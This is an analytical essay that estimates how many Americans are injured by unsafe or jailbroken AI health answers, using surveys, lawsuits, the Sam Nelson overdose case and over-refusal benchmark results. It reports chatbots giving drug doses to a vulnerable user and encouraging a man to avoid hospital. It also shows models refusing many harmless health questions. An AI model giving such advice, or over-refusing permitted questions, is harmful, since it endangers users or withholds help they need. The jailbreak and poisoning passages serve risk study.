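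Accounting for what users would have done anyway probably reduces the harm estimate more than any other adjustment. Someone who jailbreaks a model knows what he wants and has already worked around one obstacle, so after a refusal he might search the web, ask a friend, try another model or guess. Guessing could be more dangerous than getting the answer. Some jailbroken answers prevent injuries, because someone who is going to take two drugs tonight regardless may get a warning about mixing them that he would have missed after a refusal.

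### Patients whose advice someone else has altered

A patient can also receive dangerous advice without asking for anything improper if someone has tampered with the conversation, a document the chatbot reads, or the data used to train the model. Nakatsuka, Sangwon and colleagues (2025) assessed the threat from false medical information deliberately planted in training data. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a test of 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts that contained false health claims. Some prompts were real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation.

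In these tests, the researchers control what the model receives. A real attacker needs access to the patient's conversation or to something the chatbot relies on, and a reason to hurt strangers or mislead them for profit. None of the case reports, lawsuits and hospital notes described earlier involves this kind of tampering.

If an attack did reach patients, they would probably follow the advice at least as often as they follow ordinary advice. They would have no reason to be suspicious, and an attacker can choose advice that is both plausible and dangerous. Nearly all the resulting harm would also be additional, because without the attack the same patients would have received the chatbot's normal answers.

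The lack of recorded cases is only weak reassurance, because one successful attack on a popular service could mislead thousands of people at once, like the faulty update in the earlier painkiller example.

### Readers of false health material

One person with a jailbroken chatbot could produce thousands of false articles about vaccines or cancer cures. *Large language models and misinformation*, published in *The Lancet*, states that AI has sped up the growth of health misinformation. The harm depends on how much of the extra material people see.

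The amount people read doesn't grow in proportion to the amount published. Most web pages have very few readers, and a thousand new articles would mainly compete for readers with one another and with everything else online. The vaccine research also suggests that few people would see outright falsehoods and that few of the people who did would act on them.

Jailbreaks add even less harm, because someone who wants false articles has other ways to get them. People wrote anti-vaccine material for centuries without AI, and a publisher with some technical skill can now run a model that has no safeguards. Sometimes an ordinary model is enough, since Costello and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories.

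Conversations with a chatbot could be more dangerous than articles. If someone built a chatbot to talk cancer patients out of treatment and found a way to attract them, estimates based on evidence about false posts would be too low. But the operator would control the model and could choose one that needed no jailbreak.

### The marginal-risk argument

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating how much harm a technology adds. The paper is about open models, which anyone can download and run. It defines marginal risk as the increase in risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already make possible.

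Kapoor and colleagues have a six-step method for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then gives evidence that the models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

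They also worked through two examples. Open models added little risk when attackers used them to find flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. The models added considerable risk when people used them to make fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but the models made it much easier for non-experts and could produce images of a specific person. The second example shows that a technology can greatly increase a harm that was already possible.

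Kapoor and colleagues did not analyse medical advice, but people often use similar reasoning to argue that jailbroken medical answers add little harm because the information is available elsewhere, models without safeguards exist, and the user has already decided what to do. The usual reply is that a chatbot adds personal detail, patience, apparent authority and encouragement.

Most medical facts are available elsewhere, and a jailbreak that produces only those facts adds very little harm. For example, the official information for Xanax, a prescription sedative for anxiety, includes a warning against combining it with alcohol or opioids, and people discuss the effects of almost every recreational drug on web forums.

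A leaflet can't apply those facts to one person, though. Someone reducing a medicine can read that stopping suddenly is dangerous, but Wan's parents say ChatGPT gave her a schedule. A plan with doses and dates is easier to follow than a general warning, and someone who would have given up after an hour of confusing search results may follow it.

Apparent authority could have a similar effect. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) compares the drug advice ChatGPT gave one user to a Reddit comment presented as if it came from an empathetic doctor. Reddit readers can at least see that the writer is a stranger, and other users may object. But the Gallup survey and the experiment by Bean and colleagues showed that most people don't treat chatbots as infallible. Authority probably matters most for a small group of people who use a chatbot heavily and have come to rely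 on it.

**Models without safeguards exist.** Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it, and that users can remove its safeguards through further training. The medically trained version of Llama 3.1 that Li and colleagues tested is an example.

Unrestricted models matter less if the people at risk don't use them. Most people talk to a popular chatbot they already use for homework or recipes. A frightened 17-year-old may not think to look for an unrestricted model, and finding one takes knowledge and effort, though a determined chemist will manage it. The small ones that run on a home computer also often have less medical knowledge.

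The premise that unsafe models are common also becomes circular if developers rely on it. If each one drops its safeguards because others have none, unsafe models become as common as the premise assumes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere, but notes that most evaluations still don't measure added risk systematically. It adds that comparing a model with these alternatives at release can't settle how much harm the model will do later, because users may modify it. Stronger reasoning also makes a jailbroken model more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

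A chatbot's refusal is unlikely to stop users who have already decided to act, but even a small obstacle may matter to those who are undecided. In 1998 the UK limited the number of paracetamol tablets that shops could sell in one packet. People could still buy more at a second shop, but deaths from paracetamol overdoses in England and Wales fell over the following years. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall was due to the limit.

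A long conversation can also change what a person wants to do. EMARKETER describes an exchange, apparently from Winters's suit, in which he told ChatGPT that his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that most people wouldn't understand his effort to recalibrate his nervous system at home. A web page can't answer a relative's objection in this way, and a friend would probably have lost patience much earlier. The Straits Times reports that Wan's conversations sometimes went on for hours, late into the night.

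The reply is weakened by the fact that Winters received that encouragement without a jailbreak, and that ordinary conversations also offer personal detail, patience and authority. These features are good reasons to think that a chatbot can do more harm than a web search, but weaker reasons to think that jailbreaks account for much of that harm. The same features can also help people, as when a chatbot patiently persuades someone to call an ambulance.

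### The death of Sam Nelson

Nelson, a psychology student from California, died on 31 May 2025, aged 19, after months of asking ChatGPT about drugs. His mother gave SFGATE his chat logs. In May 2026, she and his stepfather filed the drug-advice lawsuit against OpenAI mentioned earlier.

In November 2023, when he was 18, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom would produce a strong high. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) describes kratom as a herbal product with opioid-like effects. Nelson wrote that he wanted to avoid an overdose and couldn't find much information online. ChatGPT refused and told him to see a health professional. Eleven seconds later he replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then", and closed the tab.

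Over the next 18 months the answers changed. ChatGPT gave him doses of illegal substances, called one plan for taking more of a drug "rational and focused", and suggested music to go with it. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) summarises the family's explanation that OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 with instructions to inform users about drugs without trying to change their minds. ChatGPT also stored a note that he had a severe substance use disorder. By the end he was sending about 1,400 messages a month.

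SFGATE is less certain about the cause. It reports that Nelson sometimes manipulated ChatGPT into answering, but also that OpenAI has acknowledged its safety training can weaken in long conversations. The warnings also never stopped completely. Two weeks before Nelson's death, a friend used his account to report that he had taken an enormous dose of Xanax, and ChatGPT urged him to get emergency help. Over the next ten hours the advice got worse, and at one point ChatGPT told him that Xanax could ease the nausea kratom causes.

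Shortly after midnight on 31 May, Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom and asked whether a small amount of Xanax would help with the nausea. Later that day his mother found him dead. A toxicology report found a fatal combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which had probably stopped his breathing. Accounts of that last conversation differ. The middle column comes from Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*.

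| | The family's lawyers | SFGATE, from the chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the subject of Xanax? | ChatGPT coached him to mix it with kratom | Nelson asked about it, and ChatGPT gave a dose |
| Did ChatGPT warn him? | Not that the mix could be fatal | Yes, it called the mix dangerous and told him not to add Xanax if he had drunk alcohol |
| Did he follow the advice? | Yes | No, because he had been drinking |

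The logs contradict the statement that ChatGPT gave no warning, and they are better evidence than a press release. According to PPC Land, even the plaintiffs accept in their complaint that ChatGPT had warned earlier in the same conversation that mixing such drugs is "how people stop breathing". CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* reports the suit's claim that ChatGPT advised the son that the combination was safe, which is also oversimplified. But the lawyers are right that ChatGPT recommended a dose of Xanax just after he told it he had taken kratom.

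Whether Nelson followed the advice is open to interpretation, because he may have accepted the recommendation but ignored the condition about alcohol. ChatGPT left him to apply that condition when it was late at night and he was probably intoxicated. Craig Smollin, the emergency doctor who warned about AI advice on poisoning, told SFGATE that he would never recommend any dose of Xanax to someone using kratom. He also criticised AI for failing to ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires.

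The case challenges the premise that the user has already decided. Nelson had decided to take drugs, but he also wanted to survive, and he often asked whether a combination was safe or whether he would be all right. The day before he died, he went to a clinic with his mother to get help. He might have listened to a firm answer, and a plan that looked safe could have made him more willing to take the risk.

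ChatGPT's apparent authority also seems to have mattered. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, his mother asked him whether ChatGPT was always reliable, and he told her that it had access to everything on the internet, so it "had to be right".

The case is weaker evidence against the other two premises. ChatGPT's drug advice used terms common on Reddit, so he could have found similar material there. He kept returning to ChatGPT rather than switching to an unrestricted model, but the logs don't cover what else he read.

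How much harm ChatGPT added remains uncertain. Nelson obtained the drugs without its help, and he might have taken the same combination that night even if ChatGPT had refused to answer. The toxicology report can't show whether he took the Xanax because of the answer. The last reply could have had a small effect even if 18 months of encouragement had made his drug use much more dangerous. The family's argument is stronger for those months than for the last reply.

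Nelson's death is also a poor example of a jailbreak. He had manipulated ChatGPT before, but on the last night he asked directly and ChatGPT answered. If the complaint is right, OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards itself.

### Rare extreme answers and common flawed ones

On Facebook, true but misleading vaccine stories did far more damage than flagged falsehoods because far more people saw them. Jailbroken medical answers may resemble the flagged falsehoods because they are extreme but rare, whereas about 1 in 20 ordinary answers may be unsafe.

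The table extends the first worked example, in which people receive 10 million medical answers in a year. All the numbers are invented, including the assumption that 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerous and was obtained through a jailbreak.

| | Ordinary unsafe answers | Jailbroken answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Share acted on | 10% | 50% |
| Injury rate | 1% | 10% |
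| Total injuries | 500 | 50 |
| Share that would have happened anyway | 50% | 80% |
| Marginal injuries | 250 | 10 |

Each jailbroken answer is 50 times as likely to injure someone as an ordinary answer, but ordinary answers still add 25 times as many injuries. Weighting the injuries by severity narrows the gap. If all 10 injuries added by jailbreaks are severe and the 250 added by ordinary answers have the same mix of severity as in the first example, Wu and colleagues' weights give 240 units of harm for jailbreaks and 680 for ordinary answers.

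The result depends heavily on how common jailbreaks are. If 1 answer in 1,000 came from a jailbreak, jailbroken answers would cause 2,400 units of harm, more than three times the total for ordinary answers. That rate seems high for the general population, since most people who ask about a headache or a blood test have no reason to use a jailbreak. It could be realistic for a service that attracts people looking for drug advice.

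The comparison with Facebook also fails because people choose to use jailbreaks. A Facebook user comes across a misleading headline by accident and may scroll past it. Someone who has worked to get an answer is much more likely to use it, but is also more likely to have found the information elsewhere if the AI had refused. The answers may also be concentrated among a few people. If a thousand jailbroken answers went to 50 users, at most 50 of those users could die of an overdose. Repeated answers could still make each user take greater risks, as Nelson's family believes happened to him.

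The vaccine figures are also a poor guide to acts that can't be undone. A parent who postpones a vaccination because of a headline can arrange it next month, but someone who takes a potentially fatal combination of drugs may have only a few hours to get treatment. So an answer that changes very few decisions can still cause deaths if those decisions are irreversible.

Another important difference is that a teenager can talk to a chatbot without an adult knowing, while parents usually decide whether a child gets vaccinated. SFGATE cites a poll in which 28% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they used AI chatbots daily. It also describes a lawsuit over a 17-year-old who, according to his parents, obtained information about a suicide method that ChatGPT had at first refused to give. Discussing another suit, over the death of a 15-year-old, Tech Justice Law quotes a parent who objects to OpenAI being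 allowed to talk to children at all.

Young people may be more impulsive and less able to recognise bad advice, and the death of a child takes away more years of life than most heart attacks. Many people would also accept less risk for children than for adults, even if the expected number of injuries were the same. But a rule that applied only to minors would not have covered Nelson, who was 18 when he first asked about kratom.

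## What numbers come out when the evidence is combined?

The evidence supports a rough estimate of how many people unsafe AI answers injure in the United States in one month. Some inputs were measured among people or AI systems dealing with health questions, some are borrowed from another country, technology or kind of decision, and the rest are assumed. The estimate treats all the advice in a conversation as one answer, because people often send several messages before deciding what to do.

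### How many health conversations Americans have

In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* reported that more than 40 million people asked ChatGPT about healthcare every day, and that healthcare made up more than 5% of all messages. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) gives a weekly figure of more than 230 million people, including those who asked about wellness. In July, CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* still put the weekly figure at "hundreds of millions". All these figures are worldwide, but the available data offer three ways to estimate an American total.

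| Starting point | Calculation | Conversations a month |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | 0.44 per user × 133 million users | About 60 million |
| ChatGPT's daily health users | 40 million × 30 days × one-sixth in the US | 200 million |
| Survey of how often people ask | Daily, weekly, monthly and occasional users added together | About 750 million |

The logs come from Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study in which a panel of Americans agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The 65,689 adults in the published figures had 3.4 million conversations, or 4.3 each per month, and 10.2% of the conversations were mainly about health. The total of 60 million health conversations per month is based on the assumption that half of American adults use ChatGPT as much as the panel did. The health share is 22% in a broader count that includes emotional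 support, which would raise the total to about 125 million.

The survey figure is probably too high. It uses KFF's data on how often adults ask AI about health. The 7% who say they ask every day would be about 19 million people, which is nearly half the number who ask ChatGPT about health each day worldwide. KFF asked about all AI tools, which explains some of why its number is so high, but people may also overstate how often they ask.

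The middle value of 200 million is based on the assumptions that a sixth of ChatGPT's health users are American and that each has one health conversation on any day they ask about health. It leaves out other chatbots. It includes questions about insurance, which rarely lead to injury, but OpenAI counts fewer than 2 million such messages a week. The true number for late 2026 may be higher because health use of AI has been growing.

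### The other inputs

The low value for the unsafe share is 2%, from the best models in MedSafe-Dx, and the middle value is 5%, from the best chatbot tested by Draelos and colleagues. The high value is 20%, from *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, which covers 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 7, and each conversation's score was that of its worst reply. About one in five conversations scored 3 or lower, the study's threshold for high risk. Depending on the country, between 4.4% and 6.0% got the lowest score, close to the middle value of 5%.

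Even 20% could be too low, because advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for a particular person. Fasting, for example, is riskier for someone with an ulcer. When the judge also saw what users had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in conversations where such information existed. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a service that lets Americans connect their medical records, which should give ChatGPT more of this context. But in most of the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the user had already given ChatGPT the information it needed. Newer models were not reliably safer. The high-risk share rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell in two of the four countries with GPT-5.2.

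For uptake, the surveys and experiments suggested a working figure of 10% and a range from 3% to 30%. A trial with real patients supports the upper part of that range. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital and randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointment. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it. Among everyone offered it, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%. If the whole effect came from the people who used it, their rate fell by 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or 27 points. The same calculation gives a 16-point rise in diagnostic tests.

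Some estimates of uptake are much higher. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of participants in a British trial said they had followed GPT-4o's advice after a 20-minute discussion about health, careers or relationships. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. But some of those people would have done the same thing without the advice, so they shouldn't count towards uptake.

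The injury rate is the weakest input. The high value of 3% comes from the British estimate of cardiovascular events over ten years among people who stopped taking statins. Researchers chose to study that decision because it was dangerous, and many unsafe answers lead to smaller or shorter risks. The middle and low values, 0.3% and 0.03%, are therefore assumptions.

Chen and colleagues found no evidence of worse short-term outcomes among patients offered the chatbot, but their trial was far too small to test these values. If 1,000 patients used it, the middle values predict 0.015 injuries.

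### Injuries from ordinary answers

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 60 million (measured per user, number of users assumed) | 200 million (measured worldwide, US share assumed) | 750 million (measured frequency, questions per user assumed) |
| Unsafe share | 2% (measured on synthetic patients) | 5% (measured on common questions) | 20% (borrowed from other countries) |
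| Uptake | 3% (assumed) | 10% (borrowed from surveys and web searches) | 30% (borrowed from a symptom checker and a hospital trial) |
| Injury rate | 0.03% (assumed) | 0.3% (assumed) | 3% (borrowed from statins) |

Multiplying down each column gives the number of injuries.

| After multiplying by | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share | 1.2 million unsafe answers | 10 million | 150 million |
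| Uptake | 36,000 people act on them | 1 million | 45 million |
| Injury rate | 11 injuries | 3,000 | 1.35 million |

The middle estimate is 3,000 injuries a month, or one for every 67,000 health conversations. If severity is split as in the first worked example, 2,400 of these injuries are mild (80%), 540 are moderate (18%) and 60 are severe (2%). With Wu and colleagues' weights, the total is about 8,200 units of mild harm.

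If the error rate from a test were also the injury rate, the first row would give the number of injuries per month: 10 million in the middle column and 150 million in the high column. Americans make about 13 million emergency department visits a month for all causes, so hospitals would almost certainly have noticed 10 million more injuries. The high figure is more than half of all adults.

The high column is implausible because an extra 1.35 million injuries a month would be equal to about a tenth of the number of all emergency visits. Both extremes are also unlikely because every input would have to be at its lowest or highest value at once.

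A fairer range allows for some inputs being too high while others are too low. Suppose each input has a 90% chance of lying between its low and high values, and the errors are unrelated and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The high values are 12.5, 10, 10 and 100 times the low ones. The base-10 logarithms of these ratios are 1.1, 1, 1 and 2. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 2.7, so the top of the combined range is about 480 times the bottom. That gives roughly 170 to 84,000 injuries a month, instead of 11 to 1.35 million.

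The inputs also depend on one another. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* rated 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms or existing conditions as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information. People are probably also more likely to act on advice about their own symptoms. Suppose a third of conversations are about symptoms or conditions, 40% of these are high-risk, and people act on the advice in 20% of them. Of the rest, 10% are high-risk and people act on the advice in 5%. People would then act on high-risk advice in about 3 of every 100 conversations, whereas multiplying the average high-risk share (20%) by the average uptake (10%) would give only 2.

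### Working back from recorded injuries

The same total can also be estimated by dividing the number of recorded injuries by the share of injuries that are recorded. The American cases described so far give a small starting count. Lawsuits concern Winters, Nelson, Wan and the man whose case CBS News covered, and lawyers announced three more in October 2026. The count also includes the man with bromide poisoning and nine patients whose delusions two clinicians linked to chatbots. Fortune (2026) reports seven more lawsuits, filed in California in 2025, which allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and psychological harm.

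That makes 24 cases in about two years, or one a month. Several are unproven allegations, and many involve long emotional conversations rather than medical advice. A thorough search would find more cases. If it found five times as many, every figure below would be five times as high.

| Share of injuries recorded | Injuries a month |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 0.6% | About 170 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.03% | About 3,000 |

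The 0.6% share of injuries that appear in public records is an assumption from the earlier illustration of how an injury becomes public. It gives a total about 18 times smaller than the middle estimate from usage. The two totals would agree only if about 1 injury in 3,000 appeared in public records.

This gap may exist because the estimate from usage is too high, most likely because fewer people act on unsafe answers or suffer injuries than the middle values assume. It may also exist because public records miss nearly all of the harm. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, so few of them are likely to suspect the information when something goes wrong.

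The two estimates also differ in severity, since the usage estimate consists mostly of mild injuries, while lawsuits and case reports concern severe ones. Comparing only severe injuries removes most of the gap. The middle usage estimate includes 60 severe injuries a month if 2% of injuries are severe, and one recorded case a month implies 33 if 3% of severe injuries are recorded. Both percentages are assumptions. If the recording rate is anywhere from 0.3% to 30%, one recorded case a month could mean between about 3 and 330 severe injuries.

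Danish hospital notes give some idea of how many cases public records miss. Olsen and colleagues found 38 psychiatric patients whose notes suggested possible harm from a chatbot, in a region of about 1.35 million people. The US population is about 250 times as large, so the same rate would produce roughly 9,500 such patients in under three years, or 280 a month. Public American sources supplied about one case a month, less than half of 1% of that number. The comparison is loose because the Danish cases show only a possible link and concern mental health rather than medical errors. Still, it suggests that a recording rate below 1% is realistic, even before allowing for cases missing from the Danish notes.

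### What people would have done otherwise

The 3,000 injuries are total harm, which includes any injuries that would have happened without AI. If the same people would otherwise have searched the web, that might be most of them, since Bean and colleagues found that AI users chose the right course of action about as often as the control group. But with 600 responses in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 5 percentage points in either direction.

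If web searches would have caused 90% as many injuries as AI, then AI adds 300 injuries a month. If searches would have caused more injuries than AI, then AI reduces the total. Both scenarios are assumptions, but the experiment gives little reason to expect a large difference between AI and web searches.

Unsafe answers add much more harm if the people who follow them would otherwise have seen a doctor. Doctors also make mistakes, so suppose 10% of the injuries would have happened even after a visit to a doctor. AI then adds 2,700 injuries a month, nine times as many as if these people would otherwise have searched the web.

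The Chinese trial complicates this assumption. According to Chen and colleagues, the chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Prescriptions fell partly because doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics, which they often overprescribe. So visits without the chatbot were not risk-free, and some of the changes probably helped. But patients with access to the chatbot said they were less likely to follow their doctors' advice.

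If we assume that a fifth of the people injured would otherwise have seen a doctor and the rest would have searched the web, the middle estimate of marginal harm is 780 injuries a month (540 + 240). The West Health-Gallup survey found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit because of AI, but those people may not have received unsafe advice, so the same share may not apply to the people injured.

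None of these figures subtracts the injuries that good answers prevent, so they estimate the marginal harm from unsafe answers, not the net effect of chatbots on health. OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost her vision. ChatGPT warned that the mother might be having a dangerous rise in blood pressure and possibly a stroke, and she sought hospital admission. OpenAI chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

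### Injuries from jailbroken answers

There seems to be no published count of how many health conversations involve a successful jailbreak. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in 2024. About a quarter had at some point tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused, often out of curiosity or for fun. The survey counted people rather than conversations and did not focus on health.

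*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) classified 2.2 million logged conversations and counted 1.6% as successful jailbreaks. A conversation counted only if software rated both the user's and the chatbot's words as toxic, so the total could include exchanges of insults and miss polite requests for a lethal dose. Some of the logs came from events where people were trying to break AI systems.

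A rough calculation suggests a lower rate for health. If a quarter of users make one attempt a year, and users have 52 conversations a year as in the Rutgers panel, about 1 conversation in 200 includes an attempt. If 1 in 50 of those attempts produces a dangerous answer, and attempts are equally common across subjects, about 1 health conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous answer. The table uses that rate as the middle value. Every input except the number of conversations is assumed.

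| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 200 million conversations | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Dangerous jailbroken answers | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Uptake | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Injury rate | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Injuries a month | 0.2 | 100 | 10,000 |

The middle value for uptake is well below the 50% in the earlier invented example, because many people who attempt jailbreaks are curious or amusing themselves. With that example's 50% uptake and 10% injury rate, 20,000 answers would cause 1,000 injuries instead of 100.

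A break-even calculation avoids choosing a single rate. It multiplies the jailbroken share by the ratio of a jailbroken answer's injury risk to that of the average ordinary answer. The result is the injuries that jailbreaks add, as a percentage of the ordinary total.

| Jailbroken share | 10 times as likely | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
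| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

If 1 in 10,000 answers is jailbroken, and a jailbroken answer is ten times as likely to injure someone as an ordinary one, jailbreaks add 0.1% to the number of injuries, or three a month. But ten times may be too low, because the average ordinary answer injures almost nobody. With the middle values, a jailbroken answer injures 1 person in 200 and an ordinary one injures 1 in 67,000, which makes the jailbroken answer about 330 times as likely to injure. Jailbreaks would then cause as many injuries as ordinary answers if they made up about 1 in 330 health conversations.

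Creo and colleagues report 1.6%, which is above that break-even point. If that rate applied to health conversations, jailbreaks would cause more injuries than ordinary answers. Their definition makes this unlikely, but only a count of health conversations could rule it out.

The marginal harm again depends on whether people would otherwise have searched the web or seen a doctor. For those who would have searched the web, the table keeps the earlier assumption that 80% of the injuries would have happened anyway, because someone who deliberately seeks dangerous information is likely to find much of it there. For those who would have seen a doctor, the table again uses 10%, although probably few people who use jailbreaks would have seen one.

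| Marginal injuries a month, middle values | Ordinary answers | Jailbroken answers |
|---|---|---|
| Would have searched the web | 300 | 20 |
| Would have seen a doctor | 2,700 | 90 |

### Which uncertainty matters most

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows how much each contributes to the uncertainty about ordinary answers.

| Input changed | Injuries at low value | Injuries at high value | High divided by low |
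|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 900 | 11,250 | 12.5 |
| Unsafe share | 1,200 | 12,000 | 10 |
| Uptake | 900 | 9,000 | 10 |
| Injury rate | 300 | 30,000 | 100 |

The injury rate is by far the largest source of uncertainty in the combined estimate. The top of the combined range is about 480 times the bottom. Knowing the injury rate exactly would reduce that ratio to about 60, while knowing the unsafe share exactly would reduce it only to about 310. Yet most research on the safety of medical chatbots measures the unsafe share, because testing a chatbot is much easier than tracking what happens to its users.

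Comparing AI with a web search instead of a doctor changes the estimate of marginal harm ninefold, almost as much as the unsafe share does. Surveys could narrow this range more cheaply by asking people what they would have done without AI, although their answers would be imperfect. For jailbroken answers, the share of conversations changes the total by a factor of 100, and uptake changes it by a factor of 50. OpenAI and other companies hold the conversation logs needed to estimate that share.

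### A fault that injures many people at once

These estimates describe an ordinary month and leave out rare faults, such as the update in the first section that made a chatbot misstate a painkiller dose for a weekend. If 1 in 200 health conversations, or 1 million a month, concerned that dose, about 67,000 people would receive the wrong dose over the two days. If half of them followed it and 5% of those were injured, about 1,700 people would be injured. The 100,000 injuries imagined earlier would require a fault about 60 times as damaging, such as one that lasted much longer or affected much more common questions.

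If a fault of this size had a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any month, it would add an average of 17 injuries to the 3,000. It would add none in 99 months out of 100 and 1,700 in the other. Hospitals might struggle to treat so many poisonings at once, which could make each one more dangerous. But a sudden cluster of identical poisonings would be easier to notice than scattered injuries, and the developer could correct the answer for everyone.

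The inputs for such an event are different too. The unsafe share for the affected question rises to 100%, and the probability of the fault depends on how developers test updates, which a survey of users can't measure. Past injuries can't establish that probability either, because if the chance of a fault were 1 in 100 each month, there would still be a 55% chance of seeing none in five years.

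## Which safeguards are proportionate to the harm?

A safeguard changes what people do next, and what they do next may also be dangerous. A chatbot that refuses a question can stop someone from following bad advice, but it can also send them to a worse source or leave them with no advice at all. A safeguard is therefore justified when:

Harm prevented > benefit removed + harm moved elsewhere

The harm prevented is all the injury that the blocked or altered answers would have caused. The benefit removed is the injury those answers would have prevented, plus anything else the user would have gained. Harm moved elsewhere is the injury that happens anyway because people turn to a website, a friend or another model.

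### A safe dose and a lethal dose

Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) an adult can safely take, and 1,000 ask how much would kill an adult. The table shows the number of serious injuries, including deaths. All the numbers are invented.

| Question and safeguard | Harm prevented | Benefit removed | Harm moved elsewhere | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
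| Safe dose, refusal | 2 | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| Lethal dose, refusal | 5 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| Lethal dose, safer partial answer | 5 | 0 | 2 | +3 |

Refusing to answer the first question does far more harm than good. Wrong answers would injure 2 people, but correct answers would protect 10, for example by pointing out that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol.

The people asking the second question include novelists, nursing students and people thinking of suicide. They may also include a parent whose toddler has just opened a packet, or someone who took too many tablets an hour ago and is frightened. A refusal withholds the figure from the five people who would use it, but three of them find it elsewhere, and the frightened person doesn't learn that they need treatment. If four of the five found it elsewhere, refusing would achieve nothing overall.

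A partial answer leaves out the harmful dose. It explains that an overdose can destroy the liver while the person still feels well and that treatment works best within hours, and gives phone numbers for a poison centre and a crisis line. The parent and the frightened person get the information they need, and someone in despair has a reason to keep talking.

### What a blanket refusal would cost

The rule also applies to refusing every medical question. In the middle estimate, Americans have 200 million health conversations with AI each month, and unsafe answers in those conversations injure 3,000 people. If those people would otherwise have searched the web, a blanket refusal would prevent only 300 of the injuries. It would do more harm than good if AI's good answers prevented more than 300 injuries that a web search would not, or one injury per 670,000 conversations. If everyone would otherwise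 have seen a doctor, the threshold would be one per 74,000.

Nobody has measured how many injuries good answers prevent, but there is some evidence of benefit. The vaccine chatbot tested by Hou and colleagues led more parents to arrange a vaccination, and the hospital chatbot tested by Chen and colleagues probably spared some patients unnecessary antibiotics.

Bean and colleagues, however, found no improvement in people's decisions about when to seek care. The benefits are best established for specific tasks. Even so, preventing one injury in 670,000 conversations is a low threshold, so a blanket refusal would probably fail the test.

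### Refusals of legitimate questions

Over-refusal means withholding or diluting an answer that would have been safe and useful. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures it in 30 models. The researchers had an AI model rewrite 2,306 harmful health requests as harmless questions that still sounded risky, and kept the 31,920 questions that at least four of seven other models judged harmless. The table shows how often some of the 30 models refused the hardest 1,000 questions.

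| Model | All subjects | Biological and chemical harm | Self-harm | Unqualified medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 86% | 85% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 83% | 77% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 72% | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 83% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 21% | 39% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 74% | 63% | 23% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

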